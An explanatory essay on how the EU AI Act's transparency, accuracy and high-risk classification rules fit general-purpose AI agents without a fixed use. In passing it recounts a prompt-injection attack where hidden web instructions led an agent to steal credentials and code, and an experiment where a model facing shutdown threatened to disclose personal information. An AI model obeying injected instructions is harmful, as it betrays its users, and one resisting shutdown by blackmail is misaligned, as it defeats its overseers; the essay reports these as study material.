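# Whether transparency duties in law can apply to general-purpose AI agents with no fixed use

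## What are instructions for use, and why do general-purpose agents strain them?

Instructions for use are the information that the maker of an AI system gives to the organisation that will run it, chiefly what the system is for and how to use it properly. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require them from December 2027 for systems it classes as high-risk, so that organisations can use these systems "appropriately". Their contents are easy to imagine for a program with one job but much harder to imagine for an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human involvement.

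A company that buys a CV-sorting program feeds it the applications for a vacancy and gets back a ranked list. Because the maker knows this before the first sale, it can write in the instructions that the program ranks applicants for office jobs, which languages it reads, how often its rankings matched those of experienced recruiters in tests, and when a person should recheck an application. A landlord who wants to rank tenants can see from these instructions that the program is the wrong tool.

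A general-purpose agent is one that its maker offers for a wide range of tasks without naming a fixed use. An agent sold for general office work, for example, can open files, browse the web, send email and fill in forms. On Monday the accounts department might use it to match invoices against orders. On Tuesday someone in personnel might give it two hundred job applications and ask for the best ten. For that task the agent is a CV sorter, but nobody has written instructions for using it as one.

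An invoice agent and a recruitment agent can be nearly the same product technically. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) groups the agents that businesses commonly run by the actions they take and the laws those actions trigger. According to the paper, the vast majority share one design, a language model that calls outside tools. Yet its table classes an agent that screens and ranks job applicants as high-risk, while an agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it begins to assess people's creditworthiness. Legal treatment, on the paper's account, depends on the field the agent works in, the kind of outside action it takes and whose rights it affects. For a general-purpose agent, all of these can change from one day to the next.

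### A rule from product safety law

The AI Act took the idea of a declared purpose from the EU's rules on physical goods, which follow a common template called the New Legislative Framework. As *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains, lawmakers set essential requirements, and European standards bodies and industry experts turn these into technical standards. If a maker follows the standards, its product is presumed to comply. The maker must also declare what the product is for before the first sale, because the product is judged against that use.

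The maker of a lathe for trained workers has to protect those workers and allow for their predictable behavior. It is not responsible when a rental firm hands the lathe to untrained hobbyists. Frohnapfel and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. In their reading, the maker is responsible for uses it could reasonably foresee, but not for arbitrary ones.

The AI Act calls the manufacturer the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It calls the customer the deployer, meaning an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the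 provider", together with the context and conditions of that use. The provider sets this purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and the deployer of a high-risk system must keep to it. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is the Act's term for use outside that purpose that the provider could have expected from ordinary human behaviour or from contact with other systems.

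Whether a system is high-risk, and so subject to the heaviest duties, also depends on its purpose. A system is high-risk if it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring.

Other definitions also depend on intended purpose. The Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". On a strict reading, a provider that has named no purpose has no performance to report. The 2026 amendments added to this dependence. A product component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

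The arrangement works for most goods because their purpose is settled before the sale. Under EU product law, a product must comply by the time it is first supplied on the EU market, and the purpose of something like a lathe rarely changes after that. If the maker is vague about the purpose, the ordinary use suggested by the product's design and construction also counts, and for a lathe that use is obvious. But the design of an agent with a browser, a file system and an email account suggests only office work in general, and its actual purpose is set later, when an employee types an instruction.

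Laptops have no fixed use either, but product law can cover them because the hazards it regulates, such as electric shock or radio interference, are the same whatever the owner types. An agent's hazards come mostly from the task. The same kind of mistake that wastes someone's afternoon when an agent matches invoices can deprive someone of a job when it ranks applicants.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, trace the difficulty to assumptions the Act never states, including that a system has meaningful bounds when it is deployed and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They consider these assumptions workable for many conventional systems but brittle for agents, whose context of use is hard to determine in advance.

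Their opening example suggests that a change of context can upset a provider's expectations even when an agent has a single, named task. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine, and the business lost money. Months later the company tried again in its own offices with improved models and better oversight tools, and results got substantially better. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This happened in 2025 and is a poor guide to how current agents would do at the job. But instructions based on the second trial in Anthropic's offices would have misled the newspaper.

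### The model, the system and the agent

A company that buys an office agent gets a model inside a system, and EU law attaches different duties to each. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The model has no user interface of its own. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a law-firm guide that Microsoft promotes, compares the model to an engine and the system to a car. In its example, OpenAI's GPT-4o is the engine and Microsoft Copilot, the assistant in which an office worker types requests, is the car. Copilot is also a general-purpose AI system, which means a finished system that is built on such a model and can serve many purposes.

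Nannini and colleagues insist that an agent is an AI system, because its legal duties depend on that classification. Beyond meeting that definition, an agent breaks a goal into steps, calls outside tools and carries out the intermediate steps without approval for each one. It also changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email or making a payment, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

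An agent and the model it runs on often come from different companies. A company that builds its own system on a general-purpose model is a downstream provider, whether or not it also made the model. It is responsible for the agent as a system, and the model's maker for the model.

The customer's own role can change too. In the guide's example, if a recruiter uses Copilot to translate or summarise CVs and then assesses the candidates herself, her employer is only a deployer. If the recruiting team uses Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. Building a second product gives the team an obvious moment to ask what it is for. But the employee with the folder of two hundred applications built nothing and only typed a request into a product the company already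 had.

EU lawmakers have already found a way to regulate AI models that have no fixed purpose. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, and the Council and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing with updates to October 2026, states that the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model's provider can therefore have duties without ever declaring what the model is for. A general-purpose agent is nearly as general as its model, but it is a system, and the strictest duties for systems still depend on their purpose.

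### The Commission's position on agents

The Act does not define agents, and the Commission, which shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities, does not think it needs to. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help-desk website, the existing definitions of system and model already cover agents. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and it will also be an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface. The rules for both therefore apply. The Commission singles out the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, which may oblige providers to build safeguards into an agent's design. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

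The Commission presents this view tentatively. It says it can hardly be more precise than "typically" because people use "agent" for different kinds of artefact, and it calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary".

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition of an AI system may not capture what agents do autonomously (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, kept to the Commission's position, saying that agents are covered "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

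The Commission has the stronger argument on the definition of an AI system. The Act's wording allows for varying levels of autonomy and for outputs that influence physical or virtual environments, which describes agents fairly well. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents satisfy every element of the definition, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most do. But being an AI system brings few duties by itself. The duty to supply instructions for use comes with high-risk status, which raises the question of purpose again.

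A 2026 amending law added the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act. The phrase appears among "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes that inspection bodies use to indicate which types of system they are competent to assess. The list creates no separate duties for providers of agents.

### When the duties apply

That amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is generally called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. The new timetable is as follows.

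| Duty | Who carries it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and other duties for general-purpose AI models | Model providers | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Notices to people who deal with an AI system, and marking of AI-made content | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2026; for systems on the market before that date, machine-readable marking from 2 December 2026 |
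| High-risk duties, including instructions for use, for the uses in Annex III | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office has so far enforced the model duties mainly through technical dialogues with companies rather than fines. It expects to continue these dialogues and plans to use its formal powers where they prove insufficient.

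The high-risk dates moved largely because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The rest, including the one on transparency, are still in progress, so a provider drafting instructions for an agent today has to work from the general wording of the Act.

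Older products get further relief. A high-risk system that is on the market before its date in the table comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For agents, much will depend on what counts as a significant change, because a provider can replace the model inside an agent without changing the rest of the product. If a new model counts as a significant design change, few agents will stay exempt for long.

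## What does "use it appropriately" require?

The phrase comes from Article 13 of the AI Act, which covers a system's design first and then its manual. Its first paragraph requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". If an office agent were asked for the ten best applicants and gave only ten names, it would probably fail this test, however good its manual. An agent that also showed which applications it had read, which files it could not open and what criteria it had applied would be more likely to pass. The system must also be transparent enough for the provider and the deployer to meet their other duties under the Act, such as the deployer's duty to monitor the system in use.

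The second paragraph requires the instructions to give "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that is relevant and understandable to deployers. A few pages could do this for a CV-sorting program. For an office agent, a complete account of every possible task would run to hundreds of pages, most of them irrelevant to any one reader. For example, the accounts department doesn't need warnings about job applicants until someone in personnel starts using the same agent.

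### What the instructions must contain

The third paragraph lists the minimum contents, twelve items in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text. A provider can state some of them for any agent it sells, but cannot state others until somebody chooses a task. The table sorts the items for a general office agent.

| Item in Article 13(3) | Can the provider state it without knowing the use? | What it could mean for an office agent |
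|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Yes | The same for every customer |
| Features that help explain an output | Yes | Whether the agent shows its plan, its sources and the tools it called |
| Changes planned at the outset, including changes in performance | Yes, if the provider knows them | Scheduled upgrades of the underlying model |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Yes | Supported browsers, update schedule |
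| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | Yes | Where the record of the agent's actions is and how to read it |
| Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | In part | A warning about malicious web pages, but none about harms peculiar to an unknown task |
| Human oversight measures | In part | How to stop the agent, but not which decisions need an expert's approval |
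| Information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | In part | What "task completed" means, but not how much weight a ranking deserves |
| Intended purpose | No | "Office work" is true but says little |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as tested and as expected | No, for expected accuracy | Scores on sample tasks, but no figure for the customer's own task |
| Performance for particular people or groups | No | The people could be applicants, tenants or patients |
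| Requirements for input data, or relevant facts about the training and test data | No | The customer decides which files the agent reads |

The items that a provider can always state are still useful. A company that knows how to read an agent's logs can find out afterwards what went wrong, whatever the task was. But Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so whether the logs are adequate depends on the use. A provider can describe what the agent records without being able to say whether those records would be enough to show a rejected applicant why they were rejected.

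Planned changes matter more for agents than for most products because the model inside an agent is easy to replace. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment. This gives providers a reason to announce model upgrades in advance. But the instructions must also cover the planned changes in performance, and a provider seldom knows how a model that does not exist yet will perform.

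Some risks come from the agent itself and others from the task it is used for. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an attack in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's credentials and code. Any agent that browses the web is exposed to such attacks, so its provider can warn about them without knowing the task. The risk that an agent will mark down a qualified applicant for a gap in her career arises only when somebody uses it for hiring.

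Oversight measures divide in the same way. The provider can explain how to interrupt the agent and switch on approval prompts, but who should approve a step depends on the step. Nannini and colleagues suggest settling this while the agent runs. The software would link each proposed action to a type of decision, such as rejecting an applicant. It would use the risks recorded for that type and live information, such as the model's confidence, to determine how much human review the action needs. Instructions could then describe the rule instead of listing every case, although somebody would still have to write the categories for each field the agent might enter.

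Half of the twelve items include a qualifier such as "when appropriate" or "where applicable". The provider of a general-purpose agent could argue that it need not report performance for particular groups, because it does not intend the agent for any particular group. The Act attaches no such qualifier to the intended purpose or accuracy, so the provider could not use that argument to omit them.

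Article 15(3) also requires providers to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions. Article 13 requires both the level that the provider has tested and the level that "can be expected". For a CV sorter, the two figures should be close, because the provider tests the program on the job it will do. The provider of a general-purpose agent tests it on sample tasks and must then forecast its accuracy on a task the provider has not seen. How far measurements on one set of tasks carry over to another is an empirical question that the Act does not settle.

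### A purpose defined by its own description

The Act's definitions give a provider little help in deciding what to write under "intended purpose". The intended purpose is whatever purpose the provider gives in its own documents and sales material. Instructions for use are the information given to the deployer about the system's "intended purpose and proper use". The provider must therefore state a purpose whose legal content comes only from the provider's own statement.

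This circle is ordinary in product law and usually does no harm, because the product limits what its maker can plausibly declare. The maker of a CV sorter also fixes its purpose by declaration, but if the instructions said it was for reading X-rays, anyone could see that they were wrong. An office agent does not limit its provider in this way. The provider could declare that the agent is for office work, for drafting documents or for drafting documents in English, and none of these statements would be false.

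Two parts of the definition somewhat limit a provider's freedom in describing the intended purpose. The intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", and "office work" is hardly specific. Sales material also counts, so an authority can compare the instructions with the advertising. If a provider's instructions limit the agent to drafting documents but its website shows a manager using it to shortlist applicants, the provider has declared both uses.

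Much else in the Act depends on how broadly the provider defines a system's intended purpose. Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit that purpose. Article 10 requires training and test data that are representative in view of it. A provider that declares "office work" as the purpose would in principle need thresholds and data covering all office work.

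What counts as misuse also depends on the purpose the provider declares. If that purpose is office work, ranking job applicants is an intended use, and the provider must describe its risks. But if the purpose is drafting documents, ranking applicants is misuse, and the provider must describe its risks only if it could have expected people to use the agent that way. The provider could hardly deny that it could have expected this if the agent can plainly read two hundred CVs.

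### Does "appropriately" mean more than "as intended"?

The Act does not define "appropriately". On a narrow reading, a deployer uses a system appropriately by staying within the provider's stated purpose, so the instructions must specify the limits of that purpose and explain how to use the system within them. On a broad reading, a deployer uses a system appropriately when it understands what the system can and cannot do, and bases its use on that understanding. The instructions must then give the deployer enough information to judge for itself whether the system suits a particular use.

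The structure of the Act supports the narrow reading. Article 8 requires providers to meet all the high-risk requirements "taking into account their intended purpose", and Article 13 lists that purpose first among the system's characteristics. The narrow reading is also much easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether the instructions name a purpose and whether the figures relate to it, but would struggle to decide whether a provider has disclosed enough about an agent's limits in general.

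Several details of the text fit the broad reading better:

- The definition of instructions for use mentions "intended purpose and proper use". If proper use meant no more than keeping to the purpose, the second phrase would add nothing. (A defender of the narrow reading could answer that it refers to correct handling within the purpose.)
- Article 13 requires warnings about foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the stated purpose.
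- Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", and to decide in a particular situation not to use it. Somebody who knows only the official purpose cannot make that decision well.

The Act's recitals, the non-binding introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation, can support either reading. Recital 72 says the information should help deployers understand a system's strengths and limitations and choose the right system, which favours the broad reading. It also says deployers should learn which uses the provider intends and which it rules out, and this supports the narrow reading. On balance the text favours the broad reading, but no court has had the chance to decide, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

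The two readings lead to different documents for an agent. The choice between them would hardly matter for a CV sorter, because an honest account of the program's limits mostly describes how well it sorts CVs.

Under the narrow reading, the provider's main task is to decide which uses to exclude. Nannini and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for a company that sells a general-purpose agent platform. The company can restrict the platform's purpose, by contract and by technical means, to exclude fields such as employment, credit and healthcare, or it can design the platform for the most demanding legal tier it can foresee. Restricting the purpose keeps the instructions short, but it also removes part of what makes a general-purpose agent worth buying. A written exclusion may not be enough, either. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026,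 a bare disclaimer would have no effect if the provider's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

Under the broad reading, the provider would have to describe the agent itself. The instructions might explain which actions the agent cannot undo, what it does when a file is missing, whether it reports a failed step or works around it, and how its results change as tasks get longer. An employee in personnel could use this information even if the provider had never considered the agent's use in hiring. She might learn that the agent tends to skip scanned documents without mentioning it, and so check whether it had read all two hundred applications.

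The weakness of the broad reading is that nobody knows all of an agent's limits. Gardhouse and colleagues point to what researchers call "jaggedness", meaning that an agent can match or beat people at one task and fail badly at another that looks similar. Article 13 requires complete information, but a provider can report only the weak spots it has found and cannot promise that there are no others. A sensible interpretation would have to treat "complete" as covering what the provider knows or could reasonably find out. The item on risks already has a similar limit, since it covers only "known or foreseeable" circumstances.

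### Accuracy without a right answer

Some difficulties would remain even if an agent had a fixed purpose. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy and consistency suit systems whose tasks are easy to specify, but suit agents poorly.

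The measures work best for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. Suppose a bank tests a credit-scoring model on 1,000 old loans that it knows were or were not repaid. If the model classifies 870 of them correctly, its accuracy is 87 percent. If the bank repeats the test every quarter and the figure stays close to 87 percent, the model performs consistently. The bank can print both facts in a manual, and another bank with similar customers can use them.

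Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. The agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so several different allocations may be defensible and none is plainly correct. Evaluators therefore can't measure its accuracy by counting correct answers. Measuring consistency doesn't solve the problem, because neither the Act nor prevailing technical standards define it. In practice, evaluators usually measure how far accuracy or robustness scores vary over time, which is of little use for accuracy if the score itself means little.

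The argument is sound, but it is less specific to agents than it first appears. A conventional program that ranks applicants has no single right answer either, so its maker chooses a stand-in, such as agreement with experienced recruiters, and reports how often the program agrees with them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that Nadja Braun Binder and Catherine Egli, in a German-language commentary on the Act, make a similar criticism of the accuracy requirement for AI systems in general. And some agent tasks do have right answers, since an invoice either matches an order or does not. The added problem with a general-purpose agent is that nobody can choose the stand-in before the sale, because the right one depends on the task, and recruiters' judgments that are reasonable for ranking applicants are useless for allocating flats.

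An accuracy score also leaves out how an agent reached its result. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, which Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude worked in a simulated company with the broad goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from internal emails that managers planned to shut it down and threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. A measure that counted only progress towards the goal would have missed the blackmail. This problem hardly arises for a credit-scoring model, because it produces a number and takes no steps along the way that could hurt anyone.

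Of the measures in Article 15, Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness the most suitable for agents. Robustness means that behaviour stays stable as conditions change, and evaluators can examine this without a fixed right answer. A provider could test whether an agent still respects a spending limit when a supplier's website is down or a customer tries to talk it into a discount. But the Act treats robustness mainly as resistance to technical faults, and it suggests remedies such as backup systems and fail-safe plans. These are of little use against an agent that works as built but pursues its goal by bad means. The paper gives the example of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations that colluded to raise margins, which a backup system would not have prevented.

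Article 15 addresses some of the difficulty of measurement by requiring the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other relevant aspects of performance. Until such methods exist for agents, a provider has to choose its own metrics. Article 9 requires those metrics to suit the intended purpose, but this gives little guidance when the purpose is as broad as "office work".

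### The draft standard on transparency

A European standard could answer many of these questions, such as how much detail an intended purpose needs. The responsible committee at CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, has moved the transparency text more than once. In February 2026, a draft called prEN 18229-1 covered transparency, logging and human oversight. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to run, the working group had sent that draft to the Commission ahead of a public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote.

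The committee then split the draft. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, listed transparency and human oversight together as Part 3. Part 1 went to enquiry on 28 May, more than fifteen months after the due date given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026). By then, the enquiry text, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. Part 3 now covers only human oversight, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry from the German standards body, gives 7 October as the end of the German enquiry.

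Transparency is now covered in Part 2, prEN 18229-2. According to its entry in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, Part 2 will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. The entry gives no enquiry date. The logging draft, which is the most advanced text, does contain a clause on instructions for use, but this clause concerns an item that a provider can already state without knowing what its agent will do.

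Drafts of the standards stay confidential until the enquiry stage, so outsiders can only guess how they treat agents. Nannini and colleagues infer from the Act's requirements that a standard on transparency and oversight must deal with systems that take many steps on their own. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation that expects the standards to fall short on agents' risks. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made.

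Once the text is finished, the Commission must still review it before deciding whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Only a cited standard gives providers the presumption that they comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, which describes this process. For the quality-management standard, more than eight months passed between the close of its enquiry and the announcement of its citation. The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, as ETUC reported. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

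That was almost nine months, even though CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted exceptional measures the previous October to speed up their work on AI. At that pace, the enquiry on the transparency standard would have to close by about mid-March 2027 for providers to have a cited standard when the duty to supply instructions begins in December 2027.

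## Which transparency duties apply to an agent sold for any purpose?

Other transparency duties already apply to agents, with or without a stated purpose. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design any system that deals directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to the images, video, audio and text their systems generate. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must label deep fakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

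An office agent could trigger several of these duties. If it emails a supplier about a late delivery, the clerk who reads the email should learn that it came from an AI. If it makes a picture for the company newsletter, the picture needs a machine-readable mark. The provider has both duties even if it did not anticipate either use, because they depend on what the agent does, not the field it works in.

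### Agents that deal with people

The duty to notify people covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, an agent meets this test if it is capable of interacting with people, even if its provider says it built the agent to work on files. These people may be the ones who instruct the agent or others it deals with while making a booking, handling correspondence, negotiating a contract or buying something.

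The Commission accepts that a provider may be unable to predict when an agent will meet a person. The provider should therefore design and instruct the agent to identify itself by default wherever it is reasonably likely to meet one, including a person who represents a company. For example, either a clerk or another program might read a message sent to a supplier's general sales address, so an agent that writes to that address should identify itself. A provider can build and test this behaviour before it knows whether customers will use the agent to chase invoices or book hotels.

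According to the European Commission's guidelines, an agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Disclosing whom the agent acts for is useful because a supplier who receives an order wants to know who will pay. But this goes further than the Commission's own summary of Article 50(1), which mentions only telling people that they are dealing with an AI. A provider could contest the additional disclosure, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

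The notice has to reach people where the interaction happens. The Commission's example is an AI label at the top of an agent's email. A sentence in the terms and conditions, hidden metadata or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough by itself. For agents that need to prove who sent them, the Commission suggests the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store attestations of an agent's identity and of what its principal has authorised it to do.

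No notice is required where it is obvious that a person is dealing with an AI, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". One of its examples is an internal assistant for trained staff in departments such as personnel or procurement. The employee who gives the office agent two hundred applications may therefore need no notice, but an applicant who gets an email from the same agent does need one. The duty no longer applies if the employee properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it herself, because the applicant is then dealing with her. It still applies if she could have reviewed the draft but did not.

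### Agents that deal only with machines

The duty does not cover background calls between AI systems if nobody intends their outputs to reach a person. The European Commission expressly says this applies to agents. For example, when an office agent queries a warehouse agent for the number of chairs in stock, neither has to disclose that it is an AI.

The exclusion is narrower than it sounds, because the Commission's guidelines also cover agents that work through other agents. Suppose the office agent settles on a new delivery date and passes it to a calling agent, which phones the customer. The office agent never speaks to her, but it is part of an arrangement in which another agent does. It is less clear whether the duty applies to two agents that negotiate a contract for two companies while nobody reads the exchange. Under the guidelines, concluding contracts can bring an agent within the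 duty, but only if the agent can interact with people while doing so. A cautious provider would have the agent identify itself anyway, since somebody will probably read the contract eventually.

The duty to mark generated content is simpler to apply because Article 50(2) names general-purpose AI systems. The duty does not cover systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. An agent that corrects the spelling in a letter would probably be exempt, but one that writes the letter would not. A provider that also makes the underlying model can build the marking into the model.

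These duties do not help an applicant whom the agent ranks without contacting her. Article 50(1) does not entitle her to a notice because she never interacts with the agent. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Her right to be told about the agent and her prospective employer's right to instructions for use therefore both depend on whether the agent is high-risk.

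### Three ways to classify a general-purpose agent

For most agents, the relevant route to high-risk status is Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Only the specific uses listed within each area count as high-risk. An agent that writes a headline for a job advertisement is not high-risk just because the headline concerns employment. It is hard to decide whether a provider that offers an agent for any task "intends" it for the listed uses.

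One answer is that the duties depend on how the provider describes the agent. The definition of intended purpose supports this, since it refers to the use that the provider specifies. ACT, a trade association for small technology developers, takes this position in *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), its reply to a Commission consultation. It wants classification to follow a system's stated purpose and instructions, not the theoretical capabilities of the underlying model. This works well for an invoice agent that its provider describes as one. But a provider could reduce its duties by writing a less specific description. For example, if it describes its product as an agent for office work and never mentions hiring, it could claim that hiring was not part of the agent's purpose.

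Another possibility is to classify an agent by its foreseeable uses. Some offices will foreseeably use a general-purpose agent to sort CVs, so the agent would be high-risk whatever purpose its provider stated. This would protect applicants more reliably, but it fits the Act badly, because the Act deals with foreseeable misuse through duties that apply only to systems that are already high-risk. If foreseeable misuse could itself make a system high-risk, the provider's stated purpose would hardly matter, and almost every capable agent would be high-risk.

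The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, treat a general purpose as including every high-risk use unless the provider consistently excludes those uses (paragraphs 11 and 12).

### Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the draft guidelines

Under paragraph 11, providers should clearly describe the intended use in their instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The description should include what the system can do and leave "no ambiguity" about its scope. A provider whose system is meant for many contexts should describe them, so that it is possible to tell whether any is high-risk.

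Paragraph 12 deals with providers that do not do this. An authority applying it to an office agent would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It gathers the provider's materials, including the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation.
2. It checks whether they present the agent as broadly applicable "across a generality of contexts and functions".
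3. It checks whether they consistently limit the agent's use or exclude high-risk uses.
4. If the presentation is broad and the limits are missing or inconsistent, it deems the intended purpose to include high-risk uses. The agent is then high-risk.

The Commission adds that this will be the case "in particular" where the system's capabilities make high-risk uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An agent that can open a folder of applications and rank them meets that description.

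The European Commission looks at how a provider presents its product overall, including in its terms of service, advertising, examples and product positioning. A provider therefore cannot rely on a disclaimer in its terms that forbids a high-risk use if its other materials promote that use. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

Providers can also use a usage policy to exclude certain uses. Paragraph 12 mentions contracts and usage policies by name, which the Act's definition does not, so such an exclusion can count if everything else is consistent with it. It is uncertain how concrete the exclusion must be. An employee who has never seen Annex III would learn little from "Not for high-risk uses under the AI Act". She would know what to avoid if the policy read "Do not use this agent to rank, filter or assess job applicants", and that wording seems closer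 to what the Commission has in mind.

Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, wrote that the passage changes some people's assumptions about general-purpose assistants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes paragraph 12 as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. In the firm's view, a provider can rebut this presumption only by taking clear and coherent steps across all its documents, which may be a high bar.

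The presumption is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 77 of the draft, where the European Commission states that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose, as defined by the provider, does not include a listed use. Read alone, this is the first answer. The two passages are compatible only if a provider that describes its agent as suitable for everything counts as having defined its purpose as everything. That is a fair reading of "any task", but a less obviously fair reading of "drafting and research" when the provider gave no thought to hiring.

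### Splitting the agent or adding a human

Two other ways out of the high-risk class look promising for agents, and the draft largely closes both.

A provider might divide the work among agents, with one extracting qualifications from CVs, a second scoring them and a third arranging interviews. Each could look harmless by itself. Under paragraph 75, the European Commission would assess the combination as a single system if its parts jointly influence decisions about individuals. The paragraph mentions agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, as long as these actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Parts that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision can stay outside that system. These would probably include an agent that only books the interview room after a person has chosen the candidates.

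The draft's more than 130 pages of examples indicate that the Commission intends to apply the high-risk rules broadly, according to *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) from WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

A provider might instead allow high-risk uses on condition that a person reviews each result. This is a sensible safety measure, but it does not change the system's classification. The European Commission explains in paragraph 70 that human involvement cannot alter the purpose a provider intends for a system, and that the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems in any case. A usage policy that allows "employment decisions only with human review" may even hurt the provider, because it acknowledges employment decisions as a permitted use.

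Human involvement can matter indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3). A system meant for a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task or improves work that a person has already completed. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. It also depends on the tasks the provider intends, and a provider that sells an agent for any task cannot easily show that the agent performs only narrow tasks in an area such as recruitment.

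### The final guidelines

The Commission had not adopted final guidelines by early December 2026, so there is no final version to compare with the draft. It moved the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy. That guide and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, give the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date.

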